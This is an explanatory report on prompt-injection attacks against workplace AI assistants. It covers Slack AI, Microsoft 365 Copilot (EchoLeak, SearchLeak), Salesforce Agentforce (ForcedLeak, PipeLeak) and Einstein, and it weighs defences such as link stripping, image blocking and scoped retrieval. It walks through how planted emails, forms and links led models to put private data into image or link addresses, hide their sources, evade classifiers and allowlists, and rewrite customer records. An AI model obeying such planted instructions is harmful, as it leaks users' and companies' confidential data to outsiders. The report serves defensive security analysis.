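The attack was also hard to trace. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributes to an answer, but it cited only the victim's private channel. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of ordinary search results for the same question. In a second demonstration, the victim asked for a colleague's messages and received a phishing link to the attacker's site that carried no private data. That time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations varied somewhat at random.

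An API key is a vivid but slightly odd example, because few people ask a chat assistant for their passwords. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, points out that the key is only an illustration and that the same method could put all kinds of private details into links.

The difficulty of the attack is less certain. The hostile message has to appear in the search results for the victim's question, and in the demonstration it named the same service as the question. PromptArmor noticed that the search also returned other messages about API keys, and inferred that an attacker might not have to name the secret. It did not demonstrate this or report how often the attack worked.

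### What permission inheritance misses

Slack checked whether the person asking was allowed to read each message. This check, called permission inheritance, is enough for ordinary search, where people only read the messages. A language model also acts on what it reads, so one message in a prompt can change what the model does with the others. It therefore matters who wrote each message as well as who may see it.

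Slack's rule requires only that the asker be allowed to read every message in the prompt. To keep the messages confidential, everyone who receives the output must also be allowed to read every message that could have influenced it.

In PromptArmor's example, the whole workspace could read the public message, but only the victim could read the private one. Under the stricter rule, an answer drawn from both could therefore go only to the victim. Showing it on the victim's screen satisfies that rule, and sending any of it to the attacker's server breaks it. But Slack applied its check when it fetched the messages, and the browser that later opened the link had no record of where the text in the address came from.

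Each private message added to a prompt can shrink the group of people who can safely see its contents, while messages from shared spaces can increase the number of people who may have written instructions in it. In a workspace of 2,000 people, a note to oneself has one permitted reader, but any of the 2,000 can post a public message that search may place beside it.

A vendor could reduce the mixing by searching only channels the user has joined. An attacker would then have to post where the victim and others might notice. But people use workplace search largely to find discussions they were not part of, so this restriction would remove much of the feature's value. It also would not stop a hostile message in a busy channel that everyone has joined.

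### Slack's reply and what stayed in dispute

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked questions over the next two days and replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information requested in the first video was in a public channel, and that every workspace member can search public messages, which it called "intended behavior."

Slack was right about its rule on public channels. That rule explains how the attacker's text reached the prompt, but it does not excuse the leak of the private key. Willison took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand the problem, but PromptArmor credited Slack's security team with replying quickly and making a real effort to understand an attack that much of the industry misunderstood.

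The findings became public on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". Slack also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In a fuller statement in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack added that the patch ensures attackers cannot exploit the issue. Neither statement explains what the patch changed, so an outsider cannot tell whether Slack restricted links in general or only blocked the pattern in the report.

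Slack described the attack as phishing, which is partly fair because the victim had to click a deceptive link. In ordinary phishing, though, the victim must then type a password into a fake page, and a careful person can stop before doing so. Here the link already contained the secret, so clicking it was enough to send the secret to the attacker. The link also appeared in an answer from the company's own software, which employees have more reason to trust than a stranger's message.

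Slack and PromptArmor also disagreed about who could carry out the attack. Slack's statement covers only people who already have an account. On 14 August, the day of the report, Slack AI had begun to use uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. PromptArmor argued that an outsider could now hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor called this highly likely but had not tested it, because it had finished its testing before the change. It advised administrators to turn off file access until Slack had resolved the problem.

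### How a link carries data out

The part of a web address after the server's name can hold almost any text, including a customer's name or a password. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. To get that text, an attacker therefore needs only to read their own server's log.

Chat products usually let the model write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, which the product then renders. In a rendered link, the visible words and the address are separate. The victim in Slack saw an invitation to log in and would have had to hover over it to see the key in the address. The vendor's code does the rendering, so the vendor can change it without changing the model.

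Having to click a link gives the user one chance to notice the leak, but images and link previews, the small page summaries that appear below a link in chat, load without a click. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* reports that Slack fetches previews by default for messages from both users and apps. If a manipulated app posts a link with private data in its address, Slack's server requests that address before anyone has read the message. Developers can turn previews off with two settings in their app's code.

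INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability register, records this flaw in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic built and later abandoned. The register rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI itself did require a click.

### What it costs to close the channel

The most complete remedy is to display every answer as plain text, without automatically turning addresses into links. This also removes clickable sources, which matter most in a search assistant because users need them to check its answers. Users would have to copy an address to follow it, and a determined or hurried user may copy one that contains private data.

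Stripping links is less drastic. The product deletes any address the model writes and adds its own links to the messages its search retrieved. Users can still check the sources, but someone who asks "where is the travel form?" has to open the original message to get the link to the form.

A vendor could soften this by keeping an address if it appears, character for character, in a retrieved message. The model then cannot add a secret to an address, but it can still reveal something by choosing which address to show. Suppose an attacker posts 36 links in advance, one for each letter and digit. Each click would reveal one character (log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits). Stealing a 20-character key would take 20 clicks, so the attack is hardly practical against a person, but it is more practical against an agent that opens pages by itself. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration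 Mitigations in New Paper* therefore suggests that an agent should not request the same address twice in a session, and notes that limited leakage would still be possible.

A third option is to allow links only to sites on a fixed list. Employees keep their links to the company's intranet and main suppliers, and lose the rest until an administrator adds them. The list has to exclude any site where outsiders can see incoming requests. Willison writes that the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can set up a page and watch what others send to it. Gend's *AI agent link safety* adds that a trusted site may redirect the visitor to an untrusted one, and that users learn to ignore the warnings such lists produce.

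OpenAI checks the full address instead of the site. According to Gend, ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if an independent index of the web already contains that exact address, since one made up to hold someone's secret would not be there. For other links, the user may see a warning that the address could include information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related check for requests that would send information the assistant learned in the conversation. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The index check would suit a public assistant better than a workplace one, because an index of the public web contains few of a company's internal pages.

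### Closing the link in version B

Version B of the ticket summariser, with its search and links, has the same structure as Slack AI. An attack on it would be easier to start than the one on Slack, because a customer can write a hostile ticket without having a help desk account.

Version B does not need most of those links, because its purpose is to point the worker to similar tickets. The vendor can have the model return ticket numbers. Ordinary code then checks that each number was among the search results and that the worker may open the ticket, and builds a link to the help desk's own site. The code also deletes any web address in the model's text. This removes the only outbound channel and the only leak path, while the worker keeps the search and the links to similar cases.

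If a customer's ticket includes a link to the manufacturer's fault notice, the summary can mention the notice but cannot link to it, so the worker has to open the ticket to follow the link. The link in the ticket is safer than one in the summary would be. The customer wrote it before the model had read anyone else's tickets, so it cannot contain anything the model found in them. It may still lead to a phishing page.

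Data can still leak in two ways, both through the worker. A hostile ticket could make the model include another customer's details in the summary, and the worker might paste them into a reply. The summary could also give a false telephone number for the worker to call. Filtering addresses prevents neither.

### Enterprise search: more to read, from more authors

In March 2025 Slack launched enterprise search, which brings results from other companies' products into Slack's search and AI answers. Slack's *Find Everything* (2025) names Google Drive and GitHub as the first sources. Slack's current administrator guide lists thirteen, including Google Mail, Microsoft Outlook, Jira and Salesforce.

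Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explicitly cites the principle of least privilege. Slack requests only the OAuth read scopes that search needs and shows them to administrators and users beforehand. When a user searches, Slack queries the outside service on that user's behalf and receives only what the user may open there. Slack does not keep the results in its databases, although the Slack app on the user's device may cache some data between reloads.

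With read-only scopes, a manipulated model cannot delete a file in Google Drive through Slack's connection. Fetching files on demand means Slack holds no second copy for an attacker to steal. It also means that someone who loses access to a document in Drive loses it in Slack at the next search, whereas a stored index could be out of date.

With either choice, a prompt still mixes text from different authors, and email makes this worse because anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in that employee's mailbox. If Slack AI draws on the mailbox to answer a question, an attacker no longer needs a workspace account, which was the main restriction on the 2024 attack as Slack described it. This follows from the design but is not a demonstrated attack on enterprise search. An administrator can reduce the exposure by allowing a source in ordinary search results but not in AI answers.

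Slack's engineering post also says that administrators and users must both opt in to each source. But according to Slack's current guide, *Search across your applications with enterprise search*, Slack may enable enterprise search automatically for organisations that use its Google Drive or Microsoft file apps, and may also connect users' accounts for those apps automatically. Enterprise search is otherwise off by default for most organisations.

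### Guardrails, and an assistant that now acts

Slack's documentation now addresses the weakness that its original design post left out. The *Guide to the Slack AI Guardrails* lists "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, URL filtering to prevent phishing, output format checks, safety instructions in the prompt, thresholds against invented answers, and content safety filters. By default, the content filters are meant to block prompt attacks, among other things. Administrators can turn these filters off, but the other guardrails stay on.

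URL filtering is the closest match to PromptArmor's attack, because it acts on the malicious link after the model has written it. The guide does not explain whether Slack compares addresses with a list of known phishing sites or looks for private data in them. A list of known sites would miss a newly registered address. The content filters fit the attack less well, because Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) says that they analyse users' queries, and the victim's query in 2024 was an innocent question. The same article states that Slack runs its models without outbound network access. This stops the model's server from contacting an attacker, but in PromptArmor's attack the request came from the victim's browser.

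Salesforce is more direct with outside developers. Its training page for people who build Slack apps, *Build trustworthy and intuitive AI experiences*, warns of "an inherent risk of prompt injection" and tells them to protect against data theft.

The assistant is also no longer read-only. Slackbot, which Slack relaunched as a personal AI agent in January 2026, can create and edit shared documents and, if the user connects a Google or Microsoft account, manage calendar events and send email. According to *Manage Slackbot access and settings*, administrators have a separate switch for each of these functions. Web search is off by default, and an administrator who turns it on can have Slackbot warn users before they open a result. Slack notes that web search may send data outside the FedRAMP boundary, which Slack had promised to respect in its first design principle. Slack automatically adds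 new functions to workspaces that have Slackbot enabled, though some of these functions have their own switch.

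## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025–2026: an assistant that reads whatever its user can read

Slack's enterprise search lets an assistant draw on a mailbox, to which any outsider can send text. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, also searches its users' mail. In 2025 researchers showed that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak a company's private data. In 2026 another team did the same with a link to Microsoft's own website.

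### Whose permissions Copilot uses

Like Slack AI, Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt. Microsoft says Copilot's sources include the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches. Copilot searches on the user's behalf and, according to Microsoft's security documentation, can open only what that user has permission to open. It also follows the other access policies of the user's organization, such as sensitivity labels, which mark a file as confidential and can restrict its use.

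This is permission inheritance again, and it works as an access control. Least privilege is narrower because it depends on the task as well as the person. Suppose an employee can open 50,000 emails, files and chat messages, and asks for a summary of a ten-email thread. The task needs 0.02 percent of what the employee can open. The rest is there for other tasks, some from projects that ended years ago.

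Copilot searches the 50,000 items and puts only a small number that match the question into the prompt. But an item can match even if the task doesn't need it or its author isn't trustworthy. For example, an attacker can write an email that matches the questions employees are likely to ask.

Broad access is useful because someone who asks what the company agreed with a supplier last spring may not know whether the answer is in an email, a contract or meeting notes. Other tasks need only a clearly defined set of data, and Copilot's design has partly reflected this. According to Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Copilot works with the open document in applications like Word, while its chat almost always searches more widely.

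### Overshared files become easy to find

Inherited permissions also expose data when no attacker is involved. Suppose a manager saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open. Few employees would come across it by browsing, but Copilot may find it for anyone who asks what managers earn, even if the file never uses those words.

It can do this because Microsoft builds an organisation-wide index that matches meaning as well as exact words. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed".

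In the salary example, nobody gains a permission, because the spreadsheet was already open to everyone. The mistake is in the company's permissions, and Microsoft tells customers to use its permission settings to give the right people access to the right content. That advice is fair, but being hard to find gave the file some protection, which a good search removes.

Microsoft recommends "just enough access", under which each user can reach only the information their job requires. This applies least privilege to people. It reduces what Copilot can reveal to a curious colleague and what an attacker can steal through that colleague. Copilot can still read more than a particular task requires, though. A payroll officer has to be able to open the salary file, but Copilot doesn't need it to summarise the officer's emails about an office move.

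### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported the first of the two attacks to Microsoft in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public sources, without reproducing it. The data moved in four steps:

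1. An outsider emails an employee. The email contains instructions for the model, worded as if they were for the employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The search retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image, with private data from the prompt in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser loads the image from an address that belongs to Microsoft Teams. The Teams service then fetches the attacker's address, and the data arrives in the log of the attacker's server.

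EchoLeak needed no click because the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, before the user has read any of it. The victim saw what looked like a broken image. In the Slack AI attack, the victim could have declined to click the link.

Although the attack is called "zero-click", it began only when the victim used Copilot and its search picked up the email. The attacker didn't have to know the victim's question in advance. Aim Labs wrote an email that covered many subjects employees ask about, and found that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

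The attack could take anything in the prompt, including the earlier conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The data the attacker got therefore depended partly on what the employee asked.

Microsoft had several defences, and EchoLeak got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email was worded like a request to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some link formats. A content security policy let the browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a service that would fetch other addresses on request. Copilot also normally cites its sources, but instructions in the email led it to leave the email out.

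### How serious EchoLeak was

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users did not need to take any action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, in an entry reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

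The same record contains two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are for an attack that is easy, needs no action from the user and exposes highly confidential data. They differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw, which fits an attack that enters through email, passes through the assistant and takes files from elsewhere.

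Ravia calls the pattern an "LLM scope violation" and argues that it breaks the principle of least privilege, because an email from outside the company has low privilege and shouldn't be able to make the model use internal data. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name. He points out that people had already found similar leaks in a dozen products, and counts this as another case of his lethal trifecta. The history supports Willison, but Ravia's version is useful to designers because it shows that they need to keep text from outside the company apart from internal data.

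Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world attack of its kind. The flaw could have let an outsider steal data from a widely used assistant that ran behind several layers of protection. The only known attackers were the researchers who reported it, and the records don't suggest that criminals were trying to exploit it.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

In June 2026 *SearchLeak*, from the data security software vendor Varonis, described another route. Varonis attacked the page where employees use Copilot to search their company's mail, meetings and files. A link to that page can include a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt and ran as soon as the page opened.

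The victim only had to have a work account with Copilot and click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox, as instructed in the link, and put the subject line of an email in the address of an image. The browser requested the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetched the attacker's address with the subject line in it.

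Microsoft tried to make the answer harmless by displaying it as plain text, but it did this only after the answer was complete. Copilot's answers appear piece by piece as the model writes them, so the browser had loaded the image before the conversion to plain text began.

In the worked example, the stolen subject line contained a security code of the kind services send to confirm a login. Varonis lists other data an attacker could have reached, including the text of emails, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans. This follows from Copilot's access to everything the victim could open, but the published steps show only the theft of a subject line.

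Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published eleven days before Varonis's account, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft rated it critical, with a score of 6.5. The company said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. It also said that it had fully mitigated the flaw, but did not explain how.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
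|---|---|---|
| How the instructions arrived | In an email from outside | In a link to Microsoft's site |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a work question | Clicked the link |
| What could leak | Whatever was in the prompt | Whatever Copilot could find for the attacker |
| How the data left | An image loaded through Teams | An image loaded through Bing |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Known exploitation | None | None |

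SearchLeak scored lower because it required a click. Microsoft's assessment otherwise matches the one behind the National Vulnerability Database's 7.5 for EchoLeak, and both rate the loss of confidentiality as high, so the lower score doesn't mean less was at stake. In one way SearchLeak was worse, because the attacker chose what Copilot searched for and didn't have to wait for the user to ask a useful question.

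### What had changed in a year

EchoLeak exploited the model's failure to separate a document from an instruction, whereas in SearchLeak the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request. Even a model that ignored every instruction in every email would have followed it. SearchLeak is closer to cross-site request forgery, after which Rehberger named his plugin attack. A simple remedy would be to put the query in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter, which adds one keystroke and shows the user the text before it runs.

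Companies were already using links of this kind on real users, though for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first, which biases later answers but does not steal data.

Both attacks sent data out in nearly the same way, using an automatically loaded image and an approved Microsoft service that fetched other addresses. Bing was already on the list of addresses from which Copilot's page could load images when Ravia published that list in 2025. In July of that year, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it looks beyond each reported flaw to protect against variants of the same problem, but it evidently missed this one.

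### Four restrictions, tested one at a time

Each restriction below would have narrowed Copilot in a different way. The results are inferences from how the two attacks worked, not measurements.

| Restriction | Effect on EchoLeak | Effect on SearchLeak | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only the open document | Stops it, unless the user has opened the hostile email | Stops it | Questions that span mail, files and chats |
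| Keep outside email out of the prompt | Stops it | Doesn't stop it, but protects outside emails | Help with mail from customers and suppliers |
| Load no remote images | Leaves a version that needs a click | Stops it as demonstrated | Pictures from other sites |
| Connect no outside plugins | None | None | Data and actions in other companies' products |

If Copilot had read only the contract on the employee's screen, the hostile email would never have reached the prompt, and the link in SearchLeak could not have searched the mailbox. Some risk remains when the open document is hostile. If an employee opens the attacker's email and asks for a summary, the email enters the same prompt as the earlier conversation, which may contain private answers. Starting a new conversation for each document would prevent this.

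Of the four restrictions, this one removes the most functionality. A search page that can read only one document is useless, and much of Copilot's appeal is that employees don't have to know where something is.

A vendor can keep more of that value by limiting retrieval to the task. When the user clicks "Summarise this thread", ordinary code can pass the model only that thread. "Prepare me for this meeting" could cover the invitation, its attachments and recent messages among the people attending. For an open question in chat, the user could choose the sources, such as one project's files or the past month's mail. The code has to set these limits from the user's click before the model reads anything, and the user has to approve any extension. Otherwise, instructions in a hostile document could cause the model to widen its search.

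Limits set by task can exclude a file that contains the decisive fact because it is outside the chosen project, and the assistant may still give a confident answer without it. Users who get a request for every extension of access will also start to approve requests without reading them. But the limits would keep most of the 50,000 items in the earlier example out of reach most of the time.

One restriction is to keep outside email out of Copilot's answers. Reddy and Gujral propose a version in which Copilot answers from internal sources by default and uses outside ones only when the user asks. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown senders never informs answers about internal projects. But their table of defences, which they call theoretical, marks the internal-only default as failing against the automatic leak. Their written argument is more convincing than the table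 for the attack as it happened, because the default would have kept the attacker's instructions out of the prompt.

The restriction would do little against SearchLeak, because the attack's instructions arrived in the link. It would have protected the security code if the code came from an outside service, as such codes usually do, but internal files would have remained exposed. Employees also forward messages from customers, so the software would have to track who wrote the text as well as who sent it.

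A researcher who mostly reads internal documents might hardly notice the loss, but salespeople and support workers get most of their important mail from outside. Reddy and Gujral would still let Copilot summarise a single outside message, as long as it doesn't combine the message with anything else. This preserves the most common use, but a salesperson couldn't ask Copilot to compare a customer's email with the internal price list.

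**Blocking remote images** would have stopped both attacks in the form the researchers showed. EchoLeak also had a simpler version, in which the user had to click a link that Copilot displayed, and SearchLeak's attacker would have had to find something similar. The gain is large compared with what users would lose, which is pictures from other websites. Few work questions need those, and Copilot could still display charts and images from the company's own files.

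The block does little unless it is complete. Copilot already limited images to approved addresses, and both attacks used one of them. Varonis advises security teams at companies that use Copilot to review their lists of approved addresses, since any approved site that fetches an address supplied by a user can pass data on. An approved address can also become unsafe later, as Salesforce found when an approved domain expired. It is safer for ordinary code to insert every image, so that the model can never write an image's address. Any check also has to run before the browser displays the text.

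Removing outside plugins would not have prevented SearchLeak or EchoLeak. Varonis points out that SearchLeak needed no plugins, and EchoLeak used only Copilot's own search and the browser. Teams and Bing, which passed the data on, both belong to Microsoft, so a plugin-free rule would not have covered them.

The two attacks could work without plugins, but plugins could have made the damage worse. If a company connects its sales records to Copilot, an attacker who controls the search may be able to reach those too. Blocking plugins limits what an attacker can steal.

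Of the four restrictions, blocking remote images is the obvious one to adopt everywhere, because it stops the automatic leak and barely inconveniences users. But it blocks only one way of sending data out. If an attacker finds another, limits on retrieval still help, because the attacker can take only what Copilot has read.

### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. In its July 2025 account, Microsoft divides its own defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

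Spotlighting and the classifier that EchoLeak evaded are both probabilistic defenses. Spotlighting marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Access controls and blocks on known leak routes are deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where it can use them, and considers reliable detection of injected instructions an unsolved problem.

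The distinction is useful, but both attacks show that a deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers. The link filter and the list of approved image addresses were ordinary code that gave the same result every time, so the filter always failed on a link format it didn't cover. A short rule such as "the model's text can never load an image" is therefore easier to trust than a long list of exceptions.

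For actions that remain risky, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user must approve and send it. Microsoft accepts that such steps make the product less convenient. Approval steps help against unwanted messages, but they couldn't have helped against EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because loading an image never required approval.

Microsoft also argues that permission inheritance limits the damage because an attacker who takes over a prompt can reach only what the user can reach. This protects other tenants and other employees' private files, but how much it helps depends on the victim's access. It may be a meaningful limit if the victim is a new intern, but a finance director can open much of what an attacker would want.

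### What administrators can change

Microsoft gives administrators several ways to narrow what Copilot reads:

- They can restrict a SharePoint site or a user's OneDrive storage to certain groups, even after someone has shared its contents too widely.
- They can limit the SharePoint sites on which Copilot may draw.
- They can run reports that find files and links with overly broad permissions.
- They can apply sensitivity labels, and use a data-loss policy to stop Copilot from summarising files with a given label.
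- They can delete old data, which also removes it from Copilot's reach.

These settings address oversharing directly and reduce what an attacker can take. If a company had labelled its acquisition plans and blocked Copilot from reading labelled files, neither attack could have extracted those plans through Copilot. Labels protect only the files that someone has applied them to, and according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, they have limitations for some outside data that reaches Copilot through agents and connectors.

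Aim's researchers have published conflicting accounts of whether a customer could have prevented EchoLeak. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, states that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options. The two accounts would be consistent if the setting arrived with the fix.

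Nothing on Microsoft's list lets customers choose which images Copilot's answers may load. Only Microsoft could close that route, and it did so about four months after Aim's report. The fix protected every customer without anyone having to install it.

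## Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow Now Assist, 2025–2026: assistants that can act

Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Salesforce, whose main product holds companies' sales and customer records, began with a similar restriction and then sold assistants that could search and change those records themselves. ServiceNow, which makes help-desk and workflow software for large organisations, did much the same. Researchers found ways to attack both companies' assistants that didn't require an outside plugin.

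### Einstein: drafts that a person sends

Salesforce's earlier generative features, sold as Einstein, wrote text from a company's records. Salesforce's white paper *Mitigating LLM Risks Across Salesforce's Gen AI Frontiers* describes how Einstein deals with each risk on OWASP's 2023 list.

Salesforce names two main controls on excessive agency. Employees can proofread and edit the model's text before they send it to a customer. Users who cannot open certain data in the application also cannot use a generative feature on it. A manipulated draft could still mislead an employee, but it would not reach a customer until the employee sent it.

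The white paper has little on plugins. Salesforce puts any plugin its hosted models need through its ordinary secure development process, which includes threat modelling and security assessments. Such a review is better suited to finding flaws in a plugin than to deciding whether the model should have it.

Salesforce also accepted that no method is certain to prevent prompt injection. It warned the model about the text that followed, kept user-supplied text in a separate prompt, placed that text early because models tend to favour the last instruction they read, and limited its length. It replaced personal details with placeholders before sending a prompt to the model, and restored them before displaying the answer. This keeps the details from the company that hosts the model, but it helps less against a malicious link if the code also restores details inside web addresses.

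### What Agentforce added

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that can look up records, then choose and run an action. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the standard actions in August 2025 included commenting on a support case, cancelling an order, finalising a reservation and resetting a password.

Salesforce restricted these actions that month, citing prompt injection. On 14 August it announced that agents would need a person's confirmation to run two actions that update contact details. On 25 August it added eight more, including the four above, and said it was applying the requirement to all standard Agentforce actions. It could only recommend the same for custom actions, which customers build themselves.

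Einstein users read a finished draft before sending it, while Agentforce users could type a request and see only the result. By August 2025, Salesforce was restoring some of that review.

### ForcedLeak: a web form that an agent read

Many companies have a website form where visitors leave a name, an email address and a note about what they need. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer. By design, this lets anyone on the internet write text into the company's customer database.

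Noma Security reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. It had put instructions for the model in the form's description field. That field holds about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), so an attacker had plenty of room for instructions.

According to The Hacker News (2025), an employee then made a routine request for Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent carried out both the request and the hidden instructions. It searched the database for information on other leads and put what it found in the address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to a domain that the attacker controlled.

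ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak. Both attacks sent data out in nearly the same way, but ForcedLeak gave the attacker more control over what to take because the Agentforce agent ran a new search on the attacker's instructions. EchoLeak could reveal only what Copilot had already put in the prompt.

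As with Copilot, limiting the search to the task would have helped even though the model followed the hidden instructions. If ordinary code had let the agent read only the lead on the employee's screen, the attacker would have received little more than their own form submission. An employee who wanted to compare leads would have needed to make a separate request, which the code could answer without including the visitors' free text.

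### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

Like Copilot, Agentforce let the browser load images only from approved domains. One of these was related to Salesforce, but its registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for as little as five dollars. The browser then treated the buyer's server as a trusted source of images.

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the approved service that passed the data on still belonged to Microsoft. Here, the list of approved domains included one that had changed owners, and nobody had checked its ownership.

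Salesforce regained control of the domain. Since 8 September 2025 it has also enforced a list called Trusted URLs, which prevents agents from sending output to addresses that aren't on it. The flaw became public on 25 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an organisation's standard Salesforce addresses work automatically, but an administrator has to approve every other domain that an agent links to or loads images from. Companies whose agents sent people to an outside feedback form or help page had to add those sites before the deadline or lose the links.

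The list covers the whole Salesforce organisation, not just its agents. A manipulated agent may therefore be able to use a domain that someone approved years ago so that a page could show a partner's logo. Administrators can also approve a group of addresses with a wildcard. PromptArmor advises against wildcards that include sites where strangers can publish content, and suggests blocking images from any domain that does not need to supply them.

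Trusted URLs would not have stopped ForcedLeak while the lapsed domain was still on the list. Every entry carries a small risk of this kind, so the total risk grows with the list. Suppose a company approves 40 outside domains, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of lapsing or falling into the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. The 1 percent is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a long list needs maintenance.

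An administrator can reduce the risk by giving each entry an owner and an end date, so that it drops off the list unless someone renews it. If nobody renews an entry that is still needed, the worst result is a broken link. A vendor can also serve all its own images from one domain that it is certain to keep.

### PipeLeak: an agent that could send email

A list of trusted addresses controls links, images and web requests, but not the email an agent sends, as Capsule Security showed in 2026 with an attack it named PipeLeak.

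The attack again began with a public lead form. According to Claw Times, which relays reports by VentureBeat and CSO Online, the hijacked agent retrieved customer data with one of Agentforce's functions and emailed it to an outsider. Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send. An account reposted by longform.social adds that the agent could collect leads in bulk, so one form submission could extract much of the database.

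Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific", because customers could have turned on human approval. Capsule disputed this. Salesforce was partly right, since the company that deploys an agent decides which actions it can take. But without an approval step, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can email anyone is dangerous in nearly every configuration, and many customers never change the default settings.

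Salesforce later said that it had fixed the scenario Capsule described and that agents' email actions now required human confirmation by default. None of the ten actions Salesforce had named in August 2025 sends email. The OECD entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (15 April 2026) also covers a similar flaw that Capsule found in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and notes that such platforms remain at risk despite the patches.

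A limit in the email tool would also have helped. If an agent's job is to answer leads, the tool can take the recipient from the lead's record and refuse any other address. That would not have been enough here, because the attacker filled in the lead's address. The tool would also have had to restrict the content, for example to approved templates, or the agent would have had to be allowed to read only that lead.

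### What write access adds

The ForcedLeak and PipeLeak attacks stole data. Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, attacked Einstein to change data instead. Einstein can run actions such as updating customer records if a company allows it. Zenity planted instructions in a customer's records through features that turn incoming emails or web forms into support cases, so the attack required no account.

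The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that when a sales representative asked about the latest cases, Einstein replaced customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. The company's staff and systems would then have sent messages meant for those customers to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found hundreds of Salesforce systems with the kind of case automation the attack needed, though not all of them necessarily let Einstein change records.

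According to Zenity, Einstein had a safeguard against this: it did not read the results of its tools, which should have prevented text in a record from affecting its next action. This effectively banned chaining within one request. Zenity bypassed the safeguard with instructions that took effect when the user asked a related follow-up question. A vendor that blocks chaining within a request therefore also has to consider what the model can read in the next one.

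The attack changed an address so that messages other people sent later, perhaps weeks after the conversation ended, would go outside the company. The model didn't need to produce a link, image or email itself. A company can block a leaking link as soon as it finds one, but after an attack on its records it also has to work out which records are wrong.

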